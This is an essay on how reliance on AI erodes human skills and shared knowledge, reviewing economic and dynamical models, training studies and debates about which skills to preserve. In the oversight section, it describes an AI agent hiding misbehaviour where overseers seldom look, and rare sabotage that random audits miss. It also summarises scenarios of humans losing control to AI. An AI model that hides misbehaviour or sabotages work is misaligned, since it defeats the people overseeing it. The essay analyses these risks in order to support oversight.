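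Critics doubt that this happened in Tasmania. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because other food gave them more for their effort, and so dropped a skill they no longer needed, much as most people no longer work out square roots by hand. Dwight Read (2006) argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment than on the size of their population. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) questioned the assumption that learners can identify and copy the best expert, and found only weak evidence linking population size to complex technology. Henrich and other researchers replied that the number of people who share knowledge matters more than the number who live in a place. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because nobody can count how many ancient Tasmanians learned from one another.

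Tasmania is therefore poor evidence that societies lose useful skills by accident. The model may still partly apply to small specialisms today. A country may have thousands of obstetricians but only a few dozen who are good at vaginal breech birth. If trainees never meet those few, they will copy someone less skilled. Unlike the Tasmanians, these trainees can read, travel and invite a teacher from abroad.

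### If AI does the junior work, who becomes senior?

In many professions, juniors learn by doing routine work that somebody pays for. A junior lawyer reviews contracts, a senior lawyer corrects the mistakes, and the client's fee covers both. If AI can review the contracts for a few dollars, the firm has to fund the junior's practice purely as training. Similarly, when vaginal breech births were common, midwives could see ten of them in the course of their ordinary shifts, but now a hospital has to arrange and pay for that experience.

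Seniors also need that experience to check AI's work. According to Communications of the ACM, law professors at Illinois found that students who used chatbots were more prone to critical errors, and someone has to be able to catch those errors. In Accounting Today's *AI raising concerns of skill erosion*, the consultant Joy Taylor wondered how well accountants who have never done the basic work will judge AI's output.

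The economist Enrique Ide built a model of this problem in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). In it, young workers pick up tacit knowledge by working with experts early in their careers, and later become the experts the next generation learns from. AI lets experts do more of the work without young assistants. Output rises at first, but fewer young people learn the skill, and growth slows later.

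In Ide's model, firms automate more early-career work than is good for society. A novice who learns a skill today can teach others in twenty years, but those future learners can't pay today's firm to hire her. He roughly estimates that automating entry-level work could lower long-run growth in US output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. After thirty years, output per person would be about 1.5 to 10 percent lower than otherwise. AI assistants can partly make up for the lost skill in the model by helping people who never learned it, but they also give young workers less reason to learn it.

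The result depends on the assumption that young people learn tacit knowledge mainly through the work that AI takes over. They might learn as much from harder work that AI lets them start sooner, or firms might train them in something like a teaching hospital. AI might also become able to do senior work before there is a shortage of seniors. A firm that stops hiring juniors now may not run short of experts until the 2040s, and by then it may need them only to check the AI or to take over when it fails.

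Employment of young software developers has fallen while hiring of senior engineers has kept growing, so the field may already be losing some of its future experts. But AI may not be the main cause, since companies that overhired during the pandemic or faced higher interest rates may also have cut back on beginners first. And fewer junior jobs don't necessarily lead to fewer experts later. A law firm that halves its intake but trains the remaining juniors twice as well may have as many good senior lawyers in fifteen years as it would have had otherwise.

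### Could recordings and AI tutors replace the teachers?

A profession today can film its experts at work, store every document they write and have an AI tutor teach beginners from these records. Earlier professions that lost their teachers had nothing like this, so their cases may make the danger look worse than it is.

Records have already helped in two of them. The accountants learned from their old software by comparing its past calculations with their own. In obstetrics, researchers studied videos and clinical records of breech births and turned what they saw into written rules, so beginners can now read what an experienced midwife might once have judged by feel. One such rule is that the head should be born within five minutes of the pelvis.

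AI could go further, because it learns from examples and doesn't need an expert to put the skill into words. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, customer-support agents apparently picked up habits through the AI's suggestions from expert colleagues they may never have met. If this works for harder jobs, much of what MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge could outlive the people who have it, provided someone records them at work before they retire.

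A beginner who knows the rules may still be unable to do the job. *The Use of 360° VR Video, Educational Videos, and High‐Fidelity Physical Models* (Yang and Bisits, 2025) describes a programme that taught vaginal breech birth to 20 staff at a Sydney hospital. An experienced obstetrician led the hands-on sessions, and ten of the staff also watched a virtual-reality film of a breech birth. All ten said that practice with a physical model was necessary, and that an ordinary video would have been just as good as the film. The staff became more confident overall, but only 12 finished the programme, and nobody checked how they did at real births. The film was not interactive, so an interactive simulator might teach more.

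Some skills also depend on a team. The OptiBreech course taught staff to start resuscitating a baby before cutting the umbilical cord. Walker and colleagues had data on eight resuscitations, and teams managed this in only two of them. In some cases other staff insisted on cutting the cord, or the equipment was fixed to a wall and couldn't reach the mother. A tutor can teach a midwife what to do, but the hospital still has to buy different equipment and persuade the rest of the team.

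AI tutors are likely to work best where practice is easy and mistakes show quickly. A programmer can run her code to see whether it works, so with good records she could probably regain a lost skill without a human teacher. AI tutors are likely to work worst where cases are rare or a mistake can kill someone. Many professional skills fall in between. A lawyer can practise on old cases, but may wait years to find out whether her advice on a contract was sound.

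Nobody seems to have tested whether beginners can learn a difficult professional skill from records and an AI tutor alone. In the studies of customer support and breech training, human experts were still available to help. A profession could test this by having a few beginners learn without the experts, using only the records and the tutor, and then asking the experts to judge the results. It has to do this before the experts retire, because afterwards nobody will be able to tell whether the beginners have learned the skill.

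## Can dependence on AI pass a point of no return?

Hospitals and the accounting firm could rebuild some of their lost skills because somebody still had them. In 2026 several groups built mathematical models to study whether a loss of skill can also reinforce itself, so that it continues even after people remove its original cause. In two of the models, skills can collapse in a way that is hard or impossible to reverse, but only under particular assumptions about how people learn and when they delegate.

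### Stable states and tipping points

A ball on a track with two valleys and a ridge between them has two stable states, one at the bottom of each valley, because it rolls back there after a small push. A valley's basin of attraction is the set of places from which the ball would roll to the bottom of that valley. The top of the ridge is a tipping point.

The ball can end up in the other valley if something pushes it over the ridge, or if the track slowly changes shape until the first valley disappears. In the second case, restoring the track's old shape doesn't bring the ball back, because it now sits in the other valley.

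When a loss of skill is gradual and reversible, skill recovers once the conditions that caused the loss are reversed. A graph of declining skill can't show whether the loss is of this kind or the kind that can pass a point of no return, because skill falls in both cases.

### How shared knowledge could run down

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, which is useful to everyone, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, which is useful for a single decision. People who study their own case learn about it and, as a by-product, add a little to general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets her own software working again. Publishing a clear explanation of the bug would help many other programmers but earn her little. In the model, nobody takes this benefit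 to others into account.

When an AI agent advises people about their own cases, they have less reason to study those cases themselves. Their decisions improve at first, but they produce less of the general knowledge that comes as a by-product of studying. The next generation starts with less of that knowledge, which makes its own studying less useful, so it may study even less.

The stock of general knowledge changes according to

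1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + *λE*ₜ) + *Σ*².

Here *X* is the precision of general knowledge, which is higher when people's errors are smaller. *E* is everyone's total effort, *λ* is the general knowledge that each unit of effort produces, and *Σ*² measures how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge outdated.

Suppose *Σ*² is 0.05 and effort adds 1 unit of precision each period. Knowledge then settles at *X* = 4, because 1/(4 + 1) + 0.05 = 1/4. If AI advice permanently halves everyone's effort, *X* falls to 3.67 in the next period and eventually levels off at about 2.9. So a single drop in effort reduces knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. Knowledge collapses only if effort keeps falling as knowledge falls.

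### When would people stop trying?

People in the model choose a level of effort *e*, which has a disutility of *e*^*α*/*α*. They increase their effort until the reward for a little more equals the added disutility, *e*^(*α* − 1). The closer the exponent *α* is to 1, the more sharply they cut their effort when the reward falls.

The reward depends on the chance of getting the general part of a decision right. When *X* is small, this chance is proportional to the square root of *X*, so effort is proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/(2(*α* − 1)). The effort needed to stop knowledge shrinking is proportional to *X*². Whether knowledge recovers depends on which of these two efforts falls faster as *X* shrinks.

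Halving the stock of general knowledge, *X*, cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter of the old level. If *α* is 1.5, people's effort falls only by half, so knowledge grows back. If *α* is 1.2, their effort falls to 18 percent of its old level, so knowledge shrinks further. When *α* is below 1.25, zero general knowledge is a stable state.

Above the line, better AI still reduces shared general knowledge, but the decline is gradual and reverses if people stop using the AI. Below the line, with moderately accurate AI, the model usually has two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI widens the range of starting points that lead to the state with none. Past a critical accuracy, the high-knowledge state disappears, and knowledge falls to zero from any starting point.

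An *α* below 1.25 implies that effort responds extremely strongly to its reward. The elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1 percent, would be above 4, so people would cut their effort by about 94 percent or more if the reward for extra effort halved. Most studies of individual workers find that working hours respond to pay with an elasticity below 1, although people may give up learning more readily than paid hours.

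Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure the elasticity. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) regard this as the model's most important gap and expect the elasticity to vary by field. Doctors, lawyers and engineers keep learning partly because of licences, legal liability and reputation, which don't disappear when AI gives good advice. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about the minimum years of medical training. A collapse would be more likely in unchecked work that people do only for the result.

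In one extension of the model, a smaller elasticity is enough for collapse because people's contributions to general knowledge fall faster than their effort. For example, if halving effort cut contributions to a quarter, the elasticity would only have to exceed 2. This could apply to answering strangers' questions online, which people may give up before their own work. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that activity on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms within six months of ChatGPT's release. But some of the reasoning once posted there may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it.

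### Can general knowledge really fall to zero?

A complete collapse also requires the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who observes a patient's symptoms but can't treat them without understanding the disease. If context-specific knowledge were worth even a little by itself, people would still make some effort to learn after general knowledge had vanished. That effort would create new general knowledge, so general knowledge would not stay at zero, although it might remain stable at a very low level.

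The assumption is hard to accept for advice from AI. A patient can benefit from the right drug without knowing how it works, and an AI agent can supply the general knowledge along with the advice or carry out the task itself. People who depended on AI in this way could live well for years with almost no general knowledge of their own, but they would be harmed when the AI failed.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider synthetic data, new knowledge that AI produces without human effort. They think this is most realistic where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. In their model, synthetic data adds a constant amount to general knowledge each period, so some always survives, but more accurate AI advice still lowers the level at which it settles. Kallel and El Louadi argue that AI already adds to general knowledge through AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures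 and similar systems in mathematics and weather forecasting. If AI adds enough, improving it could increase total general knowledge.

Even a small constant inflow preserves a disproportionate share of knowledge. In the example above, human effort added 1 unit per period and kept *X* at 4. If that effort stopped but another source added 0.1 units per period, *X* would settle at about 1.4. A tenth of the old inflow would maintain about a third of the old knowledge, because a smaller stock loses much less in each period.

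The inflow could also come from people. In the model, everyone is identical and lives for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap and that many older experts work to preserve and pass on knowledge rather than solve their own immediate problems. AI advice doesn't remove their reason to do this. Adding even a small group of such experts to the model would eliminate the zero-knowledge state, much as synthetic data does.

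This is a good objection to a permanent collapse at zero, but the supply of such experts depends, as in Ide's model, on whether novices are learning the trade today. A profession that wants Robbins's "grandmothers" in the future has to keep training some young people.

### A temporary ban, then a cap on accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. A regulator first bans AI's personalised advice, so that people have to study their own cases again and general knowledge recovers. The regulator then allows the advice again but permanently limits its accuracy, for example by adding random noise. If general knowledge is still high enough at the start, the regulator can skip the ban.

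When effort is very elastic, a ban on AI works only if it comes in time. In that case, the model has a threshold below which knowledge keeps shrinking even without AI, and AI raises that threshold. If a society's knowledge has fallen below the threshold with AI but is still above the threshold without it, a ban would rescue the society. The lower threshold is the model's real point of no return, because below it knowledge keeps shrinking even after everyone stops using AI.

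The calculation also leaves out the harm a ban does while it lasts. Acemoglu and colleagues judge a policy by average welfare over an infinite future, so losses during a ban of any finite length don't affect the result, even if people go without medical advice from AI for fifty years.

The cap would also need to be precise. For very large communities, the best accuracy is 1/*α* times the accuracy at which knowledge collapses (the collapse point). A collapse requires an *α* below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80 percent of the collapse point. A regulator who didn't know *α* could easily set the cap above the collapse point.

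Kallel and El Louadi think the cap is politically unrealistic, because no company wants to make its own product worse and countries would have to coordinate. They prefer the model's other recommendation, getting better at collecting and sharing what people learn. Better sharing raises welfare in the model whenever a high-knowledge state exists, and a country or profession can work on it alone.

### A model of skill and delegation

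Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the loss of skill itself. Let *H* be human skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes according to

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first part is learning, which requires practice and is slow for people with little skill to build on. The speed of learning is *α*, and *ε*, usually 0.01, lets people with no skill begin to learn. The second part is forgetting, at speed *β*, which increases with delegation.

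A second equation describes delegation, where *K* is the AI's ability:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*).

People delegate more when AI is better than they are (at a speed *γ*) and when others delegate (with a strength *δ*). When *K* is below 1, two states are stable, one in which people have full skill and delegate nothing, and one in which they have no skill and delegate everything. At *K* = 1, the skilled state stops being stable.

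The best-known number in the paper, a threshold near *K* = 0.85, comes from a partly random simulation of 100 people. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and 0.16 at *K* = 0.90. Park and colleagues put the threshold where skill fell most steeply. They attribute the gap between this threshold and *K* = 1 to chance events that push people over the ridge early.

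Because the system has two stable states, the outcome also depends on where people begin. In these simulations they started out with skill of about 0.8, delegating about a tenth of their tasks. A population with more skill or less delegation might tip only at a higher *K*. Park and colleagues found thresholds from about 0.82 to 0.92 when they varied the other settings, but they didn't vary the starting point in those tests.

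They also estimate *K* for real AI systems by dividing benchmark scores by human experts' scores. GPT-4, released in 2023, scores 0.86, just above the threshold, but replacing its disputed bar exam result with a lower estimate gives 0.83, just below it. By this measure, GPT-4.1 had reached 0.96 by 2025, so if the threshold were real, most of the professions these tests cover would already have passed it. Park and colleagues call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

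### How much practice would be enough?

Park and colleagues simulated rules that require people to do some of their tasks without AI, with *K* set to 0.9.

| Share of tasks done without AI by rule | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

According to the paper's abstract, 20 percent practice preserves 92 percent more capability. That is correct, but it compares skill levels of 0.305 and 0.159. People started at about 0.8, so even with 20 percent practice they lost more than 60 percent of their skill. Only the 40 percent rule kept them above 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient. Unreliable AI also helped preserve skill, which averaged 0.346 when the AI failed a quarter of the time and 0.127 when it never failed.

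The skill equation gives a simple rule for how much practice people need. If they always do a share *q* of the work themselves, learning outpaces forgetting at low levels of skill only if

*q* > *β*/(*α* + *β*).

With the baseline values Park and colleagues list, *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.03, the required share is 37.5 percent. Simulated people kept some skill with less practice than that, presumably because the simulation limits AI to about 70 percent of tasks, a limit that isn't in the published equations.

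Other values in the same paper lead to very different practice requirements. When Park and colleagues estimate forgetting from published studies, they set *α* to 1, which would make 5 percent practice more than enough. Their fit to school test scores implies about 24 percent. In a forty-hour week, the requirement could therefore be anywhere from two to fifteen hours. Employers can't use the model to set practice hours until somebody measures how fast people learn and forget the particular skill.

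### Would relearning take centuries?

According to Park and colleagues, ten years of delegation would take "centuries of sustained AI-free practice" to undo. Their own equation doesn't support this. If people stop using AI, *D* is 0 and the skill equation can be solved exactly. Starting from no skill at all, the time needed to reach a level *H* is

*t* = ln[(*H* + *ε*)/(*ε*(1 − *H*))] / [*α*(1 + *ε*)].

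For *H* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.01, this is about 4.6/*α*, or 92 steps when *α* is 0.05. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 steps, from the formula 1/(*αε*). That formula applies the very slow initial pace throughout, but in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns.

| *ε* | Steps to reach half of full skill | Steps according to 1/(*αε*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 200 |
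| 0.01 | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 138 | 20,000 |

Making *ε* ten times smaller adds about 46 steps to the recovery time rather than multiplying it by ten. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues report recovery times of 77.8 steps for *ε* = 0.01 and 28.0 for *ε* = 0.25. The exact solution gives almost the same times if people start with a skill of 0.01 instead of zero.

Recovery can be faster than the loss. At the baseline values, the skill of people who delegate everything falls from 0.8 to 0.01 in 146 steps. If they then do all the work themselves, it returns to 0.8 in 105 steps. If the decline took a decade, the recovery would take about seven years.

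Seven years is still too long in many situations. If a step were a week, regaining half of full skill from nothing would take 21 months, which is fast enough for a planned withdrawal from AI but too slow to help in an outage. The equation also keeps the speed of learning constant, so it leaves out savings, which make relearning faster for people who once had the skill, and the retirement of teachers, which makes it slower for everyone. If *α* fell as the last experts retired, recovery could take far longer, which would be a better reason to fear an irreversible loss than the one in the paper.

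The trap in this model comes from the delegation equation. For any fixed amount of delegation below 100 percent, the skill equation has only one stable state, and people reach it from any starting point. A second stable state appears only because less skilled people delegate more. The simulated people would keep delegating everything even if *K* fell to 0 and the AI could do nothing, because everyone else was doing so.

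People stop using a tool when it is useless, and an employer can order them to practise without it. But stopping can be expensive while AI works well. If a programmer's clients set deadlines on the assumption that she uses AI, she can't take a year off to relearn her trade, even if she would succeed. Competition for clients could keep a whole profession dependent on AI even if every member could regain the lost skills.

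### Where the model's numbers come from

Park and colleagues estimate the speed of forgetting from four studies of students, endoscopists, drivers and pilots. They acknowledge that each estimate uses one number from one study to set one unknown, so the model would have fitted any decline perfectly. The numbers also don't measure what the model needs.

The 17 percent figure from the Turkish mathematics classes measures a gap between two groups of students, but Park and colleagues treat it as skill that students lost gradually over four sessions. The sessions covered different topics, and the students mostly failed to learn the material in the first place.

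The 21 percent figure from endoscopy is the relative drop in adenoma detection at four Polish clinics. AI may not have caused the drop, and the studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline.

The estimate that navigation skill declines by about 30 percent was converted from a correlation of −0.68, measured in only 13 drivers. A correlation shows how closely two things vary together and can't be converted into an amount of lost skill without further data.

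The estimate that pilots lost 38 percent of their skill on average is based on 38 percent of them failing some tasks. If many pilots had slipped from just above the pass mark to just below it, 38 percent could fail after losing very little skill.

The model's largest test uses mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. With three shared parameters, the model fits the 102 scores well (*R*² = 0.946). But the data end around the time ChatGPT appeared, so they provide little evidence about AI, and many other things changed in schools over those two decades. The scores also changed gradually, and even a perfect fit to a gradual decline can't show that an abrupt one would follow.

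### A model in which AI can also help

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) tracks fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which people build up through learning and experience. Each supports the other. The model doesn't assume that AI harms people; AI can strengthen or weaken both these links and how well each ability maintains itself.

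In one version of Jolakoski and colleagues' model, AI directly weakens reasoning but helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the help is proportionally smaller than the harm, both decline. If it is between 1 and 1.89 times as large, knowledge rises while reasoning still falls. Above that, the extra knowledge supports reasoning enough that both improve. The figure of 1.89 isn't a measurement, because it depends on values chosen to resemble normal ageing.

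The model also has a tipping point if AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge enough, because the healthy stable state then disappears as AI becomes more capable. If AI affects only this link, its effect at full strength must be more than 1.23 times the normal contribution of reasoning to knowledge for this to happen. With a weaker effect, the decline is smooth within the range the researchers examined.

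People's reasoning may be harder to erode than it is in the model. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think that handing work to AI can make people lose particular skills, but raise the possibility that basic cognitive abilities are more resilient. Jolakoski and colleagues know of no multi-year record of human thinking under sustained AI use and describe irreversible decline as an open question.

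In the model, people take longer to recover from small disturbances as the tipping point approaches, which could serve as a warning sign. Recovery takes nearly twice as long when the distance to the tipping point shrinks to a quarter of what it was. A hospital might look for this by holding regular days without AI and recording how quickly its doctors return to their usual standard. But slower recovery could mean only that the doctors have forgotten more. Differences between people and random variation, which the model leaves out, would also make the signal hard to detect.

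### What data would reveal a tipping point?

Park and colleagues propose taking AI away and checking whether skill returns. They expect skill to stay near zero in people below the tipping point, whereas models of gradual decline predict recovery. But Park and colleagues' equation also predicts recovery once people do all the work themselves, so this test can't distinguish the two kinds of model.

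A better test would give people with different histories the same freedom to use AI. Researchers could recruit 200 accountants who depend on AI for tax calculations and retrain half of them until they could do the work unaided. For the next two years, both groups could use the same AI as much as they liked, and researchers would test them without it every three months. If there is only one stable state, the two groups should drift towards the same levels of skill and delegation. If there are two, the retrained accountants should keep practising by choice, and the gap in skill should last. The repeated tests matter because a slowly closing gap could look permanent after one year.

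Studying shared knowledge requires different data. Kallel and El Louadi suggest studying firms or regions that adopt AI at different times and measuring how much people's public contributions fall as the AI improves. Researchers would need access to some private chats and internal wikis to tell whether knowledge sharing had stopped or only moved out of public view. They should also count people who contribute less separately from those who stop altogether, since Kallel and El Louadi expect a collapse to come mainly from people stopping.

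Kallel and El Louadi's most distinctive test is whether AI's advice gets worse as human knowledge shrinks. The result would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't test the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which the accuracy of AI advice never changes and people become less able to use it. A fairer test would track the quality of the decisions people make with AI's help. It would have to run for a long time, because studies of new AI systems usually measure how people respond in the first year or two, while a collapse would depend on how they respond after schools, employers and professional bodies have had decades to adjust.

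## Which human skills are worth keeping if AI does the work better?

Even if AI does a job better than people can, people may one day be unable or unwilling to leave the job to it. The AI may stop working, or give bad advice that somebody has to catch. Its supplier may make demands that customers want to refuse. People also have to decide what they want AI to do. These situations require different skills, and very different numbers of people who have them.

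### From lost skills to lost control

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the word enfeeblement for an extreme loss of skill, in which people delegate so many important functions to machines that humanity "loses the ability to self-govern". In their account, organisations hand control to AI to keep up with a faster-moving world, and displaced workers struggle to get back into automated industries. People then have little reason to learn anything and less control over the future. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this hazard speculative and don't estimate its likelihood.

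They also describe risk with a rough formula: hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope. Unaided human skill mostly counts as ability to cope, because it can make an AI failure less harmful but doesn't make one less likely.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another way people could lose control, even without losing any skills. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, that reason weakens, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Skills can also decline early in this process because firms and students stop investing in abilities they expect AI to replace, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment.

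Being able to do a job is different from being needed for it. Suppose every lorry driver in a country can still drive, but automated lorries carry all the freight. A drivers' strike that would once have emptied the shops would now have no effect on deliveries. Practice can keep the drivers' skills from declining, but it can't restore the influence they had when shops depended on them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while the hardest work still required people, those people would keep some influence.

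### Working without AI

In a sudden outage, only people who are already in practice can help. They need to do a few urgent tasks tolerably well, such as keeping payments moving or deciding which patients to treat first, while most other work can wait. Each hospital or payment company needs enough of these people on every shift, because it can't borrow staff from elsewhere when a failure affects every organization at once.

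A withdrawal of AI differs from an outage because it can leave months or years to prepare. A government might ban a model, for example, or a company might give up an AI agent it no longer trusts. Many people would eventually need the full range of skills, but only their teachers would have to be ready at the start. A country that prepared only for outages might have thousands of people who could keep a service running overnight but nobody who could train a replacement workforce.

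### Catching an AI that is wrong or badly motivated

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who oversee AI agents gradually lose the skills they need for the job, because they practise the underlying task less and approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely. An agent that could predict what its overseer was unlikely to inspect could hide misbehaviour there.

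Random audits make such hiding harder. Suppose an AI misbehaves in 1 percent of cases, and an expert examines 300 cases chosen at random. If she recognises every bad case, she has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If she recognises only half, her chance falls to 78 percent, and if she recognises one in ten, to 26 percent. A few dozen excellent experts in each field might therefore be enough to judge whether an AI deserves trust.

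An audit of 300 cases would almost certainly miss very rare misbehaviour, such as an AI sabotaging one case in 100,000. Audits also come too late for patients who have already been harmed. Catching individual errors before they do harm requires a competent person wherever AI acts, which is far more expensive than auditing. Even a person who knows the task may not detect bad motives, because a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look sensible.

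### Refusing and bargaining

A customer who can manage without AI can get a better price for it. Suppose a hospital group's practised staff could do an AI system's work for an extra $3 million a year. The group wouldn't pay the supplier more than that. If the staff lost their skills, doing without the AI might cost $10 million a year in temporary workers and cancelled operations, and the supplier could charge up to that much. The skills could therefore save the group up to $7 million a year, even if the staff never have to take over from the AI.

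A second supplier may offer the same protection more cheaply, as long as switching is easy and the two don't impose the same terms. The threat to do without AI also has to be believable, and a supplier is more likely to believe a hospital that has recently worked without AI for a week than one that only has a written plan.

Citizens bargain with governments in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. They compare a state that could rely on AI to one that lives on oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens' taxes.

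A small trained reserve would help little here. If machines do 99 percent of the policing, the government has little to fear from the remaining officers. People keep this kind of influence only by doing a large share of work the state can't do without.

### Deciding what is worth pursuing

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill argue that humanity should keep its options open while it works out what it wants. According to *What is existential security*, Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of permanent catastrophe and keep it low, then reflect for a long time, and only then try to achieve its potential. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes a passage saying that during this Long Reflection people could "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". Suggested lengths range from centuries to millions of years, according to EA Forum's *Long reflection*.

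MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal in *What sort of post superintelligence society should we aim for?* He calls it viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future without having settled what that future is. The conditions he suggests include keeping a wide range of futures possible and developing people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values.

Keeping a choice open does little for people who can't judge the alternatives. Judging them takes skills such as following an argument, noticing when its conclusion conflicts with something they care about, and disagreeing with others productively. Nearly everyone who will have a say needs these skills, so it wouldn't be enough for a group of experts to keep them. People get much of the practice at school, at work and in family life. None of the experiments on AI and learning described earlier tested whether AI makes people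 worse at deciding what they value.

MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) lists four ways to keep options open: preventing autocracy, delaying decisions about space, making new institutions temporary, and slowing the rapid growth in AI's abilities. None is mainly about human skill, although he suggests slowing that growth by, among other ways, keeping human decisions essential to AI research. He also proposes giving citizens superintelligent advisers to help them keep democratic power. A citizen with an honest adviser would probably spot more bad policies than one who had practised alone for years, but she would need some judgement of her own to tell whether the adviser was honest.

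Critics of the Long Reflection object that making humanity safe would itself require huge, irreversible decisions, for example about global government. If they are right, people will need good judgement before the reflection as well as during it.

A longer reflection also makes at least one rare failure more likely. If AI had a 0.1 percent chance of failing badly each year, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 years would be 63 percent. But people would also have to keep practicing their skills for those 1,000 years, so the length of the reflection doesn't by itself make practice worthwhile. It does if one failure could permanently end the reflection, because the loss would then include all the later years.

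### The case for letting skills go

People have always let skills go, and they were usually right to. A surgeon can specialise because other people grow her food. If she also had to keep up her farming skills, she would be a worse surgeon. On this view, relying on AI is a further step in the same division of labour.

A surgeon who doesn't grow her own food depends on many farmers, who don't all fail on the same day, and she could learn farming from one of them if she had to. When AI does a job everywhere and the last human experts retire, nobody is left to teach it. Specialisation is therefore a reason to let most people drop a skill, but not everyone, unless AI systems become as numerous and independent as farmers.

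Practising without AI can also lead to deaths. Suppose 1,000 doctors each do 100 examinations a year without AI to maintain their skill, and miss one more cancer per 1,000 examinations than they would with it. Together they would miss 100 more cancers a year. A hospital system can reduce this harm by letting doctors practise on recorded cases, or by having only 100 doctors maintain the skill, which would reduce the number to 10. It needs a better reason than tradition to have doctors practise on patients without AI.

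Competition makes human skills harder to maintain. A firm that gives up a tenth of its output so that its staff can practice may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues concede that measures to limit AI's influence often sacrifice value, and that the incentive to evade them grows as they sacrifice more. They expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps.

AI may also be able to reteach a lost skill. That is a good reason to let the skill lapse, unless people would need it because AI had failed or because they no longer trusted AI.

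The most serious objection to having humans supervise AI is that a weak checker can make a strong system worse. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases, and a human checker corrects half of its errors but mistakenly overrules 2 percent of its right answers. The error rate then rises to about 2.5 percent. If the AI were wrong in 10 percent of cases, the same checker would reduce the error rate to 6.8 percent. With these figures, checking helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 3.8 percent of the time.

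Employers can partly avoid this problem by having the checker ask for a second opinion instead of overruling the AI. Checking also makes sense at a lower AI error rate if a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, as it is when an agent is about to delete a company's records. But if AI becomes reliable enough, and missed errors and false alarms do similar harm, routine human checks should stop. Random audits would still be useful, because people need to find out whether the AI is as reliable as they think.

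Mitchell and colleagues answer two further objections. The first is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. The difference is real, but they also rely on workers' own reports and the brain recordings of essay writers, which are weak evidence of lasting harm. The second objection is that better alignment, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

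Deliberately maintaining a skill is most valuable when AI works well enough that people stop practising but may still fail when a great deal is at stake. Employees would stay in practice without deliberate effort if AI failed every day, because they would have to repair its mistakes. If AI never failed or misled anyone, almost the only reasons to keep skills would be bargaining power and people's wish to decide things for themselves.

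### What mathematicians want to keep

Mathematicians are arguing about which of their skills matter. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week before the declaration. The medallists accept that AI can solve important problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).

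The Fields medallists' argument is partly about never-skilling, in which people never acquire a skill in the first place. According to Liu Jia (2026) in *陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主联合发警告！*, they say that mathematicians set problems largely to develop students' research abilities. After someone solves a famous problem, others spend years explaining and simplifying the solution until students can learn it. The medallists fear that this process will break down if AI produces answers faster than people can absorb them.

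Open problems would then be scarce training cases, like breech births. Willison (2026) quotes Terence Tao, one of the medallists, who warns that AI users are mining good problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it, so researchers may stop sharing promising ideas. Beginners can still practise on solved problems. The shortage would mainly affect people learning to do research, unless AI's results also lead to enough good new problems.

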